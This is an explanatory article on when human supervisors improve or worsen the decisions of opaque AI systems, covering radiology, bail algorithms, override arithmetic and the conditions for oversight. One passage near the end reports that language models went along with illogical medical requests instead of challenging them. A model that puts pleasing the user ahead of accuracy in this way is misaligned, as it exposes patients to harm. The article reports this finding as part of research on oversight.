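# Human supervision of opaque AI decision systems: when a person can correct the machine, and when trusting it is an excuse

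## How a person comes to supervise a system that cannot be explained

In human supervision of AI decision systems, a program processes a scan, a loan application or a camera's view of the road and recommends a decision, which a person accepts, changes or rejects before it takes effect. The idea is older than machine learning. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) adopts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of "human supervisory control", in which operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it while it runs the process. Some systems now give better answers than the people who check them, without giving reasons that those people could use.

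### A mark on a mammogram

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on ten months of fieldwork, begun in January 2019, among radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. In the breast imaging department, each radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes on each case. The radiologist first studied the mammogram, a set of X-ray images of the breast, and formed a judgement, then clicked once to lay the AI tool's results over the image. The results showed only shapes around the spots that the tool classified as malignant. One doctor could not see how a group of marked calcifications (small calcium deposits) differed from the unmarked ones, and said, "They all look identical to me."

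The parts of this scene recur wherever people supervise such systems. The input is the mammogram, and the recommendation is the mark on it. The radiologist is the supervisor, the person who must accept, change or reject the recommendation before it takes effect. The supervisor overrides the recommendation by changing or rejecting it, for instance by judging the marked spot to be normal tissue. The outcome is what happens to the patient, who is either told that she is not currently at risk or sent for more imaging, a biopsy or treatment.

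In that department, the radiologists disagreed with the tool in the large majority of cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, and they mostly dismissed its marks after a cursory look. It is unclear whether they were right, because the hospital lacked full follow-up on its patients. One radiologist called a woman back for more images because of an area the tool had not marked. A week later a colleague judged the area benign from the new images, so following the tool might have spared the patient a visit.

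Ignoring such tools is not clearly the cautious choice. *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one system, working alone and without earlier mammograms to compare, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine sets of test data. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to AI-supported or ordinary screening, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's 2026 position paper. These results do not transfer directly to the American hospital, because the Swedish software not only marked spots but also gave a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two read the images, as *AI software as a third reader in breast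 cancer screening* explains. But they show why a screening programme would want the machine. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* adds that Germany has too few radiologists, and that they interpret hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer.

### Where the opacity comes from

A system is opaque when the person who must act on its output cannot follow how it got from input to output. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the software. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) lists three common sources: deliberate concealment, a user's lack of technical knowledge, and the size or complexity of the model. All three feel alike to a radiologist using the system, but they need different remedies.

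Disclosure helps most when a system is opaque because someone is concealing how it works. The systematic review *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* reports that intellectual property clauses restrict the sharing of source code and model architecture. A hospital or regulator with enough leverage could insist on seeing both. Doctors who cannot read the code would then need training, or a colleague who could explain it to them. Few doctors seem to want the code anyway. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. Both groups thought that clinicians could do without a full explanation of the algorithm, but wanted the system to present its reasoning and limits in a form radiologists could use.

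Some systems are too complex to explain even when everything about them is disclosed. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, distinguishes two versions of this problem. Some programs are too long for anyone to check line by line within a lifetime. In others, the steps interact and feed back on one another, so nobody can trace an output to particular causes, even though every operation can be inspected. Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish training opacity (experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters) from inference opacity (experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output). A diagnostic model often has millions of parameters, more than a person can keep in mind at once. The radiologist looking at the mark faces inference opacity and cannot get the reason from the vendor, who does not know it either.

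Children's radiologists at the same hospital, for example, used a tool that estimated the maturity of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand. Two of them debated whether it was using the wrist bones, and had no way to find out. Commercial secrecy probably wasn't the reason, since the tool came from a research institution.

Even if the model itself stays closed, a vendor can publish how often the system errs, which patients it handles badly and what data it was trained on. Hatherley and colleagues argue that such information can sometimes justify a clinician's decision to accept or override an output.

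Some philosophers object that people are just as opaque. Peters describes an experiment in which participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked for reasons. Most participants did not notice, and sincerely explained a choice they had never made. The philosophers argue that if people so often invent their reasons after the fact, it is a double standard to demand better ones from a machine. Peters replies that a person who gives a reason often commits to it, and afterwards tries to think and act in line with it. A program that generates explanations for another program's outputs does neither. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and allows that machines may be more accurate overall. The difference still matters in practice to a supervisor, because a radiologist, for example, can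 hold a colleague to a reason the colleague gave last week.

### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

People use "human in the loop" for different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these jobs by cause and effect, essentially by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the system produces no output, the person is a "gate", who must approve each decision. If the output goes ahead anyway, the person is a "switch", who watches and may intervene. Someone who reviews the records afterwards can change only future decisions, for example by having the system's settings adjusted.

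At level five of an older scale of automation, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this small step changes the kind of role a person has. They seem right, if only because a distracted person holds up the work at level five but lets everything through at level six.

Watching differs from later review in that the person can still stop a decision, however long ago the system made it. An official who checks a week's decisions in one batch before the office releases them is still watching. After release, the same official is a later reviewer. One person can also hold several roles at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change (a gate), picks its own route unless the driver objects (a switch), and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The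 driver can influence the braking only beforehand, through settings such as the trigger distance.

The radiologist supervises the system by accepting or rejecting its output before it is used. A driver watching an automated car is also a supervisor, because not intervening amounts to accepting what the car does. Someone who reviews a decision only after it has taken effect is not a supervisor, because it is too late to reject it.

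Requiring a person's approval guarantees very little. Someone who approves every case is causally necessary but useless as a check, and Baum and Laux do not call that oversight. They say an overseer must be prepared and positioned to intervene, and so to reduce the risks substantially. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this problem in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. Bank employees formally made the lending decisions, but they relied on the score systematically, as Barot (2024) recounts in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, and the court treated the scoring itself as an automated decision.

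### How much the person can change

How much a person can change is a separate question from whether the process waits for them. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) analyse it in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* using the oracle machine, a concept from the mathematical theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that at certain steps sends a question to an outside source, in this case the person, and continues once it has the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if the program can continue in different ways after it and still reach different outputs; the power to halt the program does not count.

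Here T is the program and f is the person's way of answering. In *trivial monitoring*, T makes no real queries. It computes the same result whatever f is, and the person can only let that result through or stop it. In *endpoint action*, T presents the person with some material w and outputs their answer, f(w) (a "many-one reduction" in mathematics). In *involved interaction*, T makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer can change the rest of the computation (a "Turing reduction"). Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three with a route planner.

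| Arrangement | What the person can change | The route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Whether the result takes effect | It displays one route, which the driver takes or ignores |
| Endpoint action | The final choice | It displays several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | The information used, the path of the calculation and even the kind of answer | The driver enters a wish to visit a sibling; after questions about timing, luggage and company, it may suggest a train or another day |

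The number of questions alone does not distinguish the arrangements. Twenty yes-or-no questions, all fixed in advance, are mathematically equivalent to one question with 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible answers, so they fall short of involved interaction. The formalism is limited because it treats these as equivalent even though a person can manage twenty questions but not a menu of a million options.

The breast radiologists had endpoint action. They wrote the report after the tool finished, but they could not enter the fact that a marked spot was an old scar and rerun the analysis. The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 had less control. Chiodo and colleagues class that case as trivial monitoring, because the operator could brake or take the wheel but could not affect how the software interpreted the scene. The label suits the software better than the car, since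 a driver who takes the wheel does more than stop a program. The system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but first warned the operator, who was looking down, with 0.2 seconds left, which is roughly human reaction time.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, since each real query is another chance to notice a fault or bring in a human value. They concede that the more the person's answers and the machine's steps shape each other, the harder it becomes to work out afterwards which of them caused a bad result. Their preference also assumes that the person's answers are good, but Barot, who reviewed the experimental literature for the French data protection authority, found that human intervention sometimes makes a system's results worse. The arrangement limits what a supervisor can correct, and how much they correct within that limit depends on which errors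 they can recognise.

### Errors that show and errors that look right

An obvious error is a wrong output that a competent person can recognise without knowing how the system works. Lebovitz and colleagues saw an example in the hospital's chest department, where another tool marked possible lung nodules (small growths that are sometimes cancerous) on CT scans. A radiologist used his knowledge of anatomy to quickly identify two of the marked places as bits of bone protruding from the chest.

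A plausible error is a wrong output that looks right to a competent person. Barot describes a psychiatry experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, sometimes with a machine's recommendation and a brief justification. Some recommendations were wrong, meaning that they differed from an expert panel's view. In those cases, clinicians who saw the recommendation made worse choices than clinicians who had none.

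That result could also be due to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A clinician with this bias might have accepted an obvious error as well. A record of the final choices alone does not show whether an error was impossible to detect or whether nobody checked for it.

Two rates describe a supervisor's performance. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the supervisor overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of its right outputs that they override. Judging performance requires both, because a supervisor can reach a 100% catch rate by rejecting every output or a 0% false-override rate by approving every output.

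To calculate either, somebody has to know which outputs were wrong, and this may never become clear in ordinary cases. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) covers 46 cancers found between two rounds of screening. An AI model had given 19 of them a low risk score. Radiologists who went back to the screening images classed 12 of those 19 as free of cancer. The 12 low scores may be plausible errors that the radiologists could not detect either, or the tumours may have grown after the scan, in which case the scores were correct. Seeded errors avoid this uncertainty because they are outputs already known to be wrong, which someone places among real cases to measure the catch rate.

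### Two questions about the same person

An institution that has a person supervise an opaque system gets someone who might correct its mistakes and who can be held responsible for the result. According to *Society-in-the-Loop*, a human in the loop offers assurance that someone would bear the consequences of a mistake and would therefore try to avoid it. One of the hospital's chest radiologists told Lebovitz and colleagues that she would still be responsible when the AI tool disagreed with her, and asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?"

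Her remark raises the questions of when this person can improve the result and when trusting the machine is an excuse for a bad one. The second depends on reasonable reliance, meaning trust in a source that meets the standard of care, so that the person who relied on it is not at fault. Swiss and German criminal law has a version for teamwork, called the principle of trust. People who share a task may expect the others to act carefully, unless there are signs that they do not. This rule is about people, and applying it to a machine raises a separate difficulty.

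The two questions are easy to confuse, and Chiodo and colleagues fear that confusing them will create scapegoats, people blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A radiologist who follows a plausible error may have had no realistic way to improve the result, whereas one who accepts a piece of bone as a tumour had every chance to do so.

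## Deciding whether a human check will improve the results

A person who can override a machine can correct its errors, but can also overturn its right answers. A radiologist reviewing the spots that software has marked as possible tumours, for example, may rightly dismiss a piece of bone but may also dismiss a real tumour. A human check therefore improves the results only when the benefit of the corrections outweighs the harm from wrong overrides.

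### The break-even rule

Suppose that a machine gets a share e of its cases wrong, and that its supervisor has a catch rate of c and a false-override rate of f. Out of all cases, the supervisor then corrects a share e × c and spoils a share (1 − e) × f. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the check helps only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

A hypothetical supervisor who catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the right answers reviews 10,000 cases from each of two machines.

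| | Machine wrong in 2% of cases | Machine wrong in 0.2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before the check | 200 | 20 |
| Right outputs before the check | 9,800 | 9,980 |
| Errors corrected | 100 | 10 |
| Right answers overturned | 98 | about 100 |
| Wrong results after the check | 198 | about 110 |

The supervisor removes two errors in 10,000 when checking the weaker machine, but raises the number of errors from 20 to about 110 when checking the better one, despite working equally well in both cases.

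This happens because a better machine leaves fewer errors to catch and slightly more right answers to overturn by mistake. A supervisor who overturned 1% of the right answers would do net harm even if they caught all 20 errors. A supervisor who caught half the errors could overturn no more than about one right answer in a thousand and still break even. A power to override any output for any reason therefore becomes riskier as the machine improves, unless the supervisor becomes more selective at the same pace. An institution can also limit the power to the kinds of error that people recognise reliably.

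The two mistakes rarely cost the same. Let M be the harm that a correction prevents and W the harm that a mistaken override causes. The condition becomes

e × c × M > (1 − e) × f × W

For the better machine in the example, a correction would have to do about ten times as much good as a mistaken override does harm. That is plausible in some kinds of work. In breast screening, a radiologist who calls back a woman the machine cleared may find a cancer, while a mistaken callback means some unnecessary images. A radiologist who dismisses the machine's mark may spare a woman those images but risks missing a cancer. A hospital should make this calculation separately for each kind of override, and may find that it wants radiologists to call back women the machine cleared but not to dismiss the machine's marks.

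The rule also assumes that every caught error is then corrected. This holds when there are only two possible answers, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. But a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. If the supervisor in the example found the right answer for only 80 of the 100 caught errors, the check would make the results worse even with the weaker machine, because the 98 mistaken overrides would outnumber the corrections. The rule also leaves out the supervisor's pay and the delay.

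### Telling errors apart, and being ready to object

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes the supervisor's task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The paper separates sensitivity, or how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, or how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. If sensitivity stays the same, objecting more often raises both the share of errors caught and the share of correct decisions wrongly challenged.

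In this model, every output gives the supervisor some impression that something is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for wrong outputs than for right ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and response bias is how strong the impression must be before the supervisor objects. Lowering that threshold catches more errors but also spoils more right answers, whereas greater sensitivity lets the supervisor catch more errors without spoiling more right answers.

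*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for sensitivity, which in the notation used here is

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For the supervisor in the example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so d′ is 2.33. The same work gives the threshold that maximises the expected value of the decisions. The supervisor should object only when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

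β = (1 − e)/e × W/M

With equal costs, β is 49 for the machine that errs in 2% of cases and 499 for the one that errs in 0.2%.

If the impressions follow normal curves of equal spread, we can calculate the supervisor's results at the best threshold. With the weaker machine, the catch rate falls from 50% to about 31%, but the supervisor now overturns only 0.23% of the right answers. This gives 61 corrections and 22 mistaken overrides, a net gain of 39 instead of 2. With the better machine, the supervisor should object so rarely that the net gain is less than one case in 10,000. So a supervisor who sets the threshold perfectly does not worsen a very good machine's results, but hardly improves them. Urging supervisors to be more critical can make the results worse if they respond by objecting on weaker evidence.

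Accuracy figures alone will not show where the threshold lies. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that two ways of presenting a machine's advice can lead to equally accurate decisions while one of them shifts how much evidence people demand. An institution that records only how often its staff are right could miss this shift until the costs or the error rate changed.

### What experiments with teams have found

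The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that measure people alone, a machine alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the machine.

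For someone deciding whether to put a supervisor over a machine that could run by itself, the relevant comparison is between the team and the machine alone, not between the team and people alone. A team can easily beat an unaided person because the machine is good, even if the person makes the machine's results worse. The team fell short of the machine by 0.54 when the machine alone was stronger than the people, but beat both, by 0.46, when the people were stronger.

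One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds from pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, the participants identifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors (17 of 27 percentage points). Those judging hotel reviews changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine, though they did not test this.

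The results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were crowdworkers or students doing unfamiliar tasks. The average is therefore an unreliable estimate of the effect a particular hospital's radiologists would have.

That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but again fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allow this second comparison, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, the matching pattern is quite striking because almost none of the studies overlap with those in the earlier analysis.

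Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. When people received the AI's explanations without feedback, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty around that figure includes zero. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern. The pattern does fit the signal-detection account, since people who never learn which objections were mistaken have little chance to adjust their threshold. Many working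 supervisors don't learn this either, including the breast radiologists whose hospital lacked full follow-up.

### Judges who override risk scores

Bail hearings provide evidence from real decisions by experienced professionals. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence and recommends release or detention, but the judge makes the decision.

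Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A judge may override the algorithm just to release more people, which doesn't show whether the judge is skilled, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They also couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, they could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar defendants would have behaved if a stricter judge had released them.

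According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the judges often overrode the algorithm, detaining 12% of the defendants it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

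The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it did not have. A court could not easily have picked them out in advance, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, for defendants who looked similar on paper, and had similar experience and political affiliations. The one difference was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A supervisor's override rate is easy to count, but it is therefore a poor guide to whether the overrides are any good.

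*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that points the other way. The experiment randomly varied whether a judge saw the recommendation of a widely used risk score, and the analysis covered 1,891 cases. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in roughly 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points and did not change how often the judge was mistaken. But following the score automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

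The two findings are less contradictory than they look. In the Wisconsin cases decided without the score, the judge imposed cash bail 25% of the time, whereas the score would have recommended it in 36% of cases. Some of the score's disadvantage may come from this stricter threshold rather than a poorer ability to tell risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues designed their comparison to remove such differences, while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued. A court that wants to know whether its judges improve on a tool needs both comparisons, because it can change a poorly set threshold without changing the rest of the tool.

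Judges' thresholds also depend on the personal consequences they would face for an error. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40%, as one would expect if judges faced less blame for a bad outcome when they followed the algorithm. The influence looks smaller across the wider literature. Dyevre (2026) concludes in *Man and machine* that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

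### Doctors working with AI

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they relied on the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. In that review, doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

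The review supports the claim that the doctors added nothing on average, which may be reason enough not to pay for the check, but it does not show that they made the results worse. Emanuel and his co-authors also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. One of them runs a health-AI company and another invests in OpenAI.

Studies of doctors with language models have so far been too small to settle the matter. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Only two could be pooled to estimate diagnostic accuracy, which was 1.59 times as high with AI as without. The confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the data are compatible with AI greatly reducing accuracy or greatly improving it. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors working with AI did not consistently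 outperform it.

Two later randomised studies tested clinicians working with AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who received an AI's opinion before forming their own scored 9.9 percentage points higher on diagnosis than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who received it afterwards scored 6.8 points higher. That is a good reason to give clinicians the AI, but it doesn't show whether they improved on the AI's own answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared assisted physicians with the AI alone. The physicians' odds of success were 1.24 times those of the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so they may have improved on the AI's results, made no difference or made them worse.

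### Where teams beat both the human and the machine

Teams of people and machines have their clearest advantage where the people are already better than the machine, as in the bird example. That condition is becoming harder to meet as machines improve, but people can also contribute in other ways.

Writing may be one task where a human check improves the results. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combining a human with AI produced an average gain of 0.19 over the better of the two alone on tasks that involved creating something, compared with a loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. The gain rested on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Later, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared texts about end-of-life care in intensive care. Health professionals gave high marks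 for medical validity to an estimated 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised, 65% of the texts by physicians alone and 53% of those by AI alone. A physician revising a draft can keep the good paragraphs and fix the bad ones, whereas a supervisor of a yes-or-no decision can only accept or reject it.

Another option is to divide the work between the person and the machine. In nearly all the older experiments, each made the complete decision and the person had the last word. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. In their 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better team results, but the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

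Another option is independent aggregation, in which the person answers without seeing the machine's output and a fixed formula combines the two answers. Berger and colleagues note that studies of this arrangement regularly find teams that outperform both the person and the machine alone. It works because people and machines tend to make different errors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, which reports on a study where groups of several people and several AI systems diagnosed written cases most reliably. For formulas that weight each answer by confidence, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* makes calibration a condition, meaning that a person or machine that is surer should also be right more often.

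Aggregation uses a formula to combine the person's judgment with the machine's, so the person can influence the decision but not veto it. Someone whose judgment is weaker than the machine's can then add information without being able to overturn its strong answers at will. But that person is no longer a supervisor, because the formula determines which decision takes effect.

### The conditions for effective oversight

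An institution that can't yet measure its supervisors' rates can still check whether they are in a position to do the job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for this in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve that. In handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones unchanged, well enough that person and system together do better than either could alone.

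They set three preconditions for monitoring the system:

- The relevant information must be available to the supervisor in time.
- The supervisor must be able to notice it.
- The supervisor must interpret it correctly.

Two more conditions apply to intervening. The supervisor must be able to act, which takes authority, skill and willingness, and the situation must allow a suitable intervention. The operator of the Uber test car, for example, had the authority to brake but not the time.

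The preconditions fit the break-even rule fairly well. Sensitivity falls when supervisors lack information, fail to notice or interpret it correctly, or stop paying attention. But the rule assumes that a supervisor who detects an error will correct it, so it does not hold when the supervisor cannot act.

Meeting all five does not guarantee a good result. The bail judges had the case files, the training and full authority to decide, and most still did worse than the algorithm. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found it useful for exposing gaps. In hiring, for instance, they found that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. They have not tested whether organisations that satisfy the framework suffer less harm.

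They also describe systemic oversight, a form of later review that leads to retraining or redesigning the system. When the machine is very accurate, this may be a better use of a person's time than checking individual decisions. An engineer who finds the common cause of 10 errors can remove them without the risk that a reviewer will wrongly change some of the 9,980 correct answers.

### Purposes other than accuracy

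Some people will object that this arithmetic considers only accuracy, when a human check also has other purposes. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, lists several, including giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, making someone accountable, and slowing the process down in useful ways. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), likewise says that effective oversight should improve fairness and accountability, among other things.

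The calculation can take account of part of this objection. Langer and colleagues treat an unfair output as an error that a supervisor may or may not detect, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness. An institution can also give more weight to errors that affect people who are already badly off. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges might have been pursuing other goals. They got similar results when they weighted offences by social cost or looked separately at groups of defendants by race and age. The few judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also fairer.

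Dignity and accountability are harder to quantify and may justify a check that fails the break-even rule, but they do not always require a general power to override. An official can hear an applicant, explain the decision and send a doubtful case for a second examination without being free to replace any output on a hunch. Accountability does require some real power over the result. If a public authority keeps a general power to override for these reasons, it ought to know how many extra wrong decisions it is accepting, because the people who receive them also have a claim to dignity. With the better machine in the example, the number is about 90 in every 10,000.

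## Looking for the errors that people can see

An institution that allows overrides only for errors people recognise reliably has to tell its supervisors what to look for. They cannot retrace the machine's route to its answer, but they can compare the answer with the case in front of them. They can do this by asking five questions in order:

1. Is the input correct, and does it belong to the right case?
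2. Did anyone test the system on this kind of case?
3. Is the output possible?
4. Does it conflict with a fact that the system did not have?
5. What follows if it is wrong?

The reviewer checks the input first because the next three questions are pointless if it is wrong. If a hospital has loaded another patient's scan, the output may be accurate about the wrong person. The remedy is to run the system again with the right scan, which is safer than guessing at a replacement answer.

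The second question depends on information from the vendor, such as the ages of the patients in the test data. A tool tested only on healthy children may still give a precise-looking bone age for a child with a rare bone disease. The number may be right, but the published error rate no longer applies, so the supervisor should decide as if the machine had given no answer. Drivers in Germany have a similar duty to take over when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for automated driving no longer hold.

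AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, can produce impossible outputs. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. The programs had presented what the patient said as the doctor's findings. Anyone who knows the consultation was by telephone can delete such an entry without any risk of removing a correct one.

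Other errors are plausible, and only someone who knows the patient can spot them. Bala (2026) describes a scribe's note from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, that recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it. Another included an instruction for a patient to start taking aspirin that nobody had prescribed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that 31 physicians in that pilot used the scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. According to Bala, 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors.

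The last question is about how much suspicion is enough to act on, not how to detect errors. For the machine in the previous section that errs in 2% of cases, the threshold β was 49 when a missed error and a needless override did equal harm. If a missed error does 49 times as much harm, β falls to one, and the supervisor should object as soon as the evidence points towards an error at all.

### Mistakes that no competent person would make

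A system that outperforms experts on average can still mistake a piece of bone for a tumour. A program trained on labelled scans has only the patterns that helped it match the labels, whereas a radiologist also knows what a body is. Those patterns can fail in ways that a radiologist's knowledge would not.

Some errors that people can see come from unfamiliar inputs. A program that sorts images into ten categories will normally assign one of the ten to any image, even a picture of something else, unless its designers gave it a way to decline.

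Another is a misleading correlation in the training data. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine. A program can then predict illness quite well by recognising which images came from that machine, without having learned anything about lungs. Tests at the same hospital will not reveal this. The errors start when the program is used at a hospital that X-rays everybody with portable machines. This is why the second question is about the kind of case and not just overall accuracy.

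Researchers have also shown that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change the label a classifier gives it. A supervisor cannot see the cause of such an error, and can catch it only if the label is absurd.

Errors can also come from missing context. A tool that summarises a long medical record must first retrieve the relevant parts, and it may miss some. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) points out that a doctor can check an invented statement against its source but can't do the same for a document that the tool never retrieved. Such errors are therefore likely to go undetected, though according to the article, no large study is known to have measured their effect.

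Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports that language models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests, even though they had the information to do so. A competent doctor with the same information would have objected.

### The professor with the broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for overriding a formula. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs, so nobody sensible would stick with its prediction.

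Meehl meant this as an exception. By 1954, when he published his review of the evidence, about 20 studies had compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and the statistical method did at least as well in all of them.

Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema, which is odds of nine to one. A new fact makes staying at home more likely than going only if it is more than nine times as common among similar people who stay at home as among those who go. A broken leg easily meets that condition, but if looking tired is only twice as common among those who stay at home, it lowers the chance of a cinema visit only to 82%.

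People tend to mistake ordinary details for exceptional facts that justify overruling a statistical prediction. According to the overview *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, statistical methods outperform even experts who have seen the statistical result, apparently because the experts give too much weight to their own judgement. Most of the bail judges in the previous section fit this pattern.

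So a fact should count under the fourth question only if somebody can verify it, the system demonstrably did not have it, and it would change the answer almost by itself. An impression of the defendant's manner in court fails at least the first and third conditions.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Meehl's example assumes that the supervisor learns of the decisive fact. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real staff who had access to such facts when a fault gave them wrong scores.

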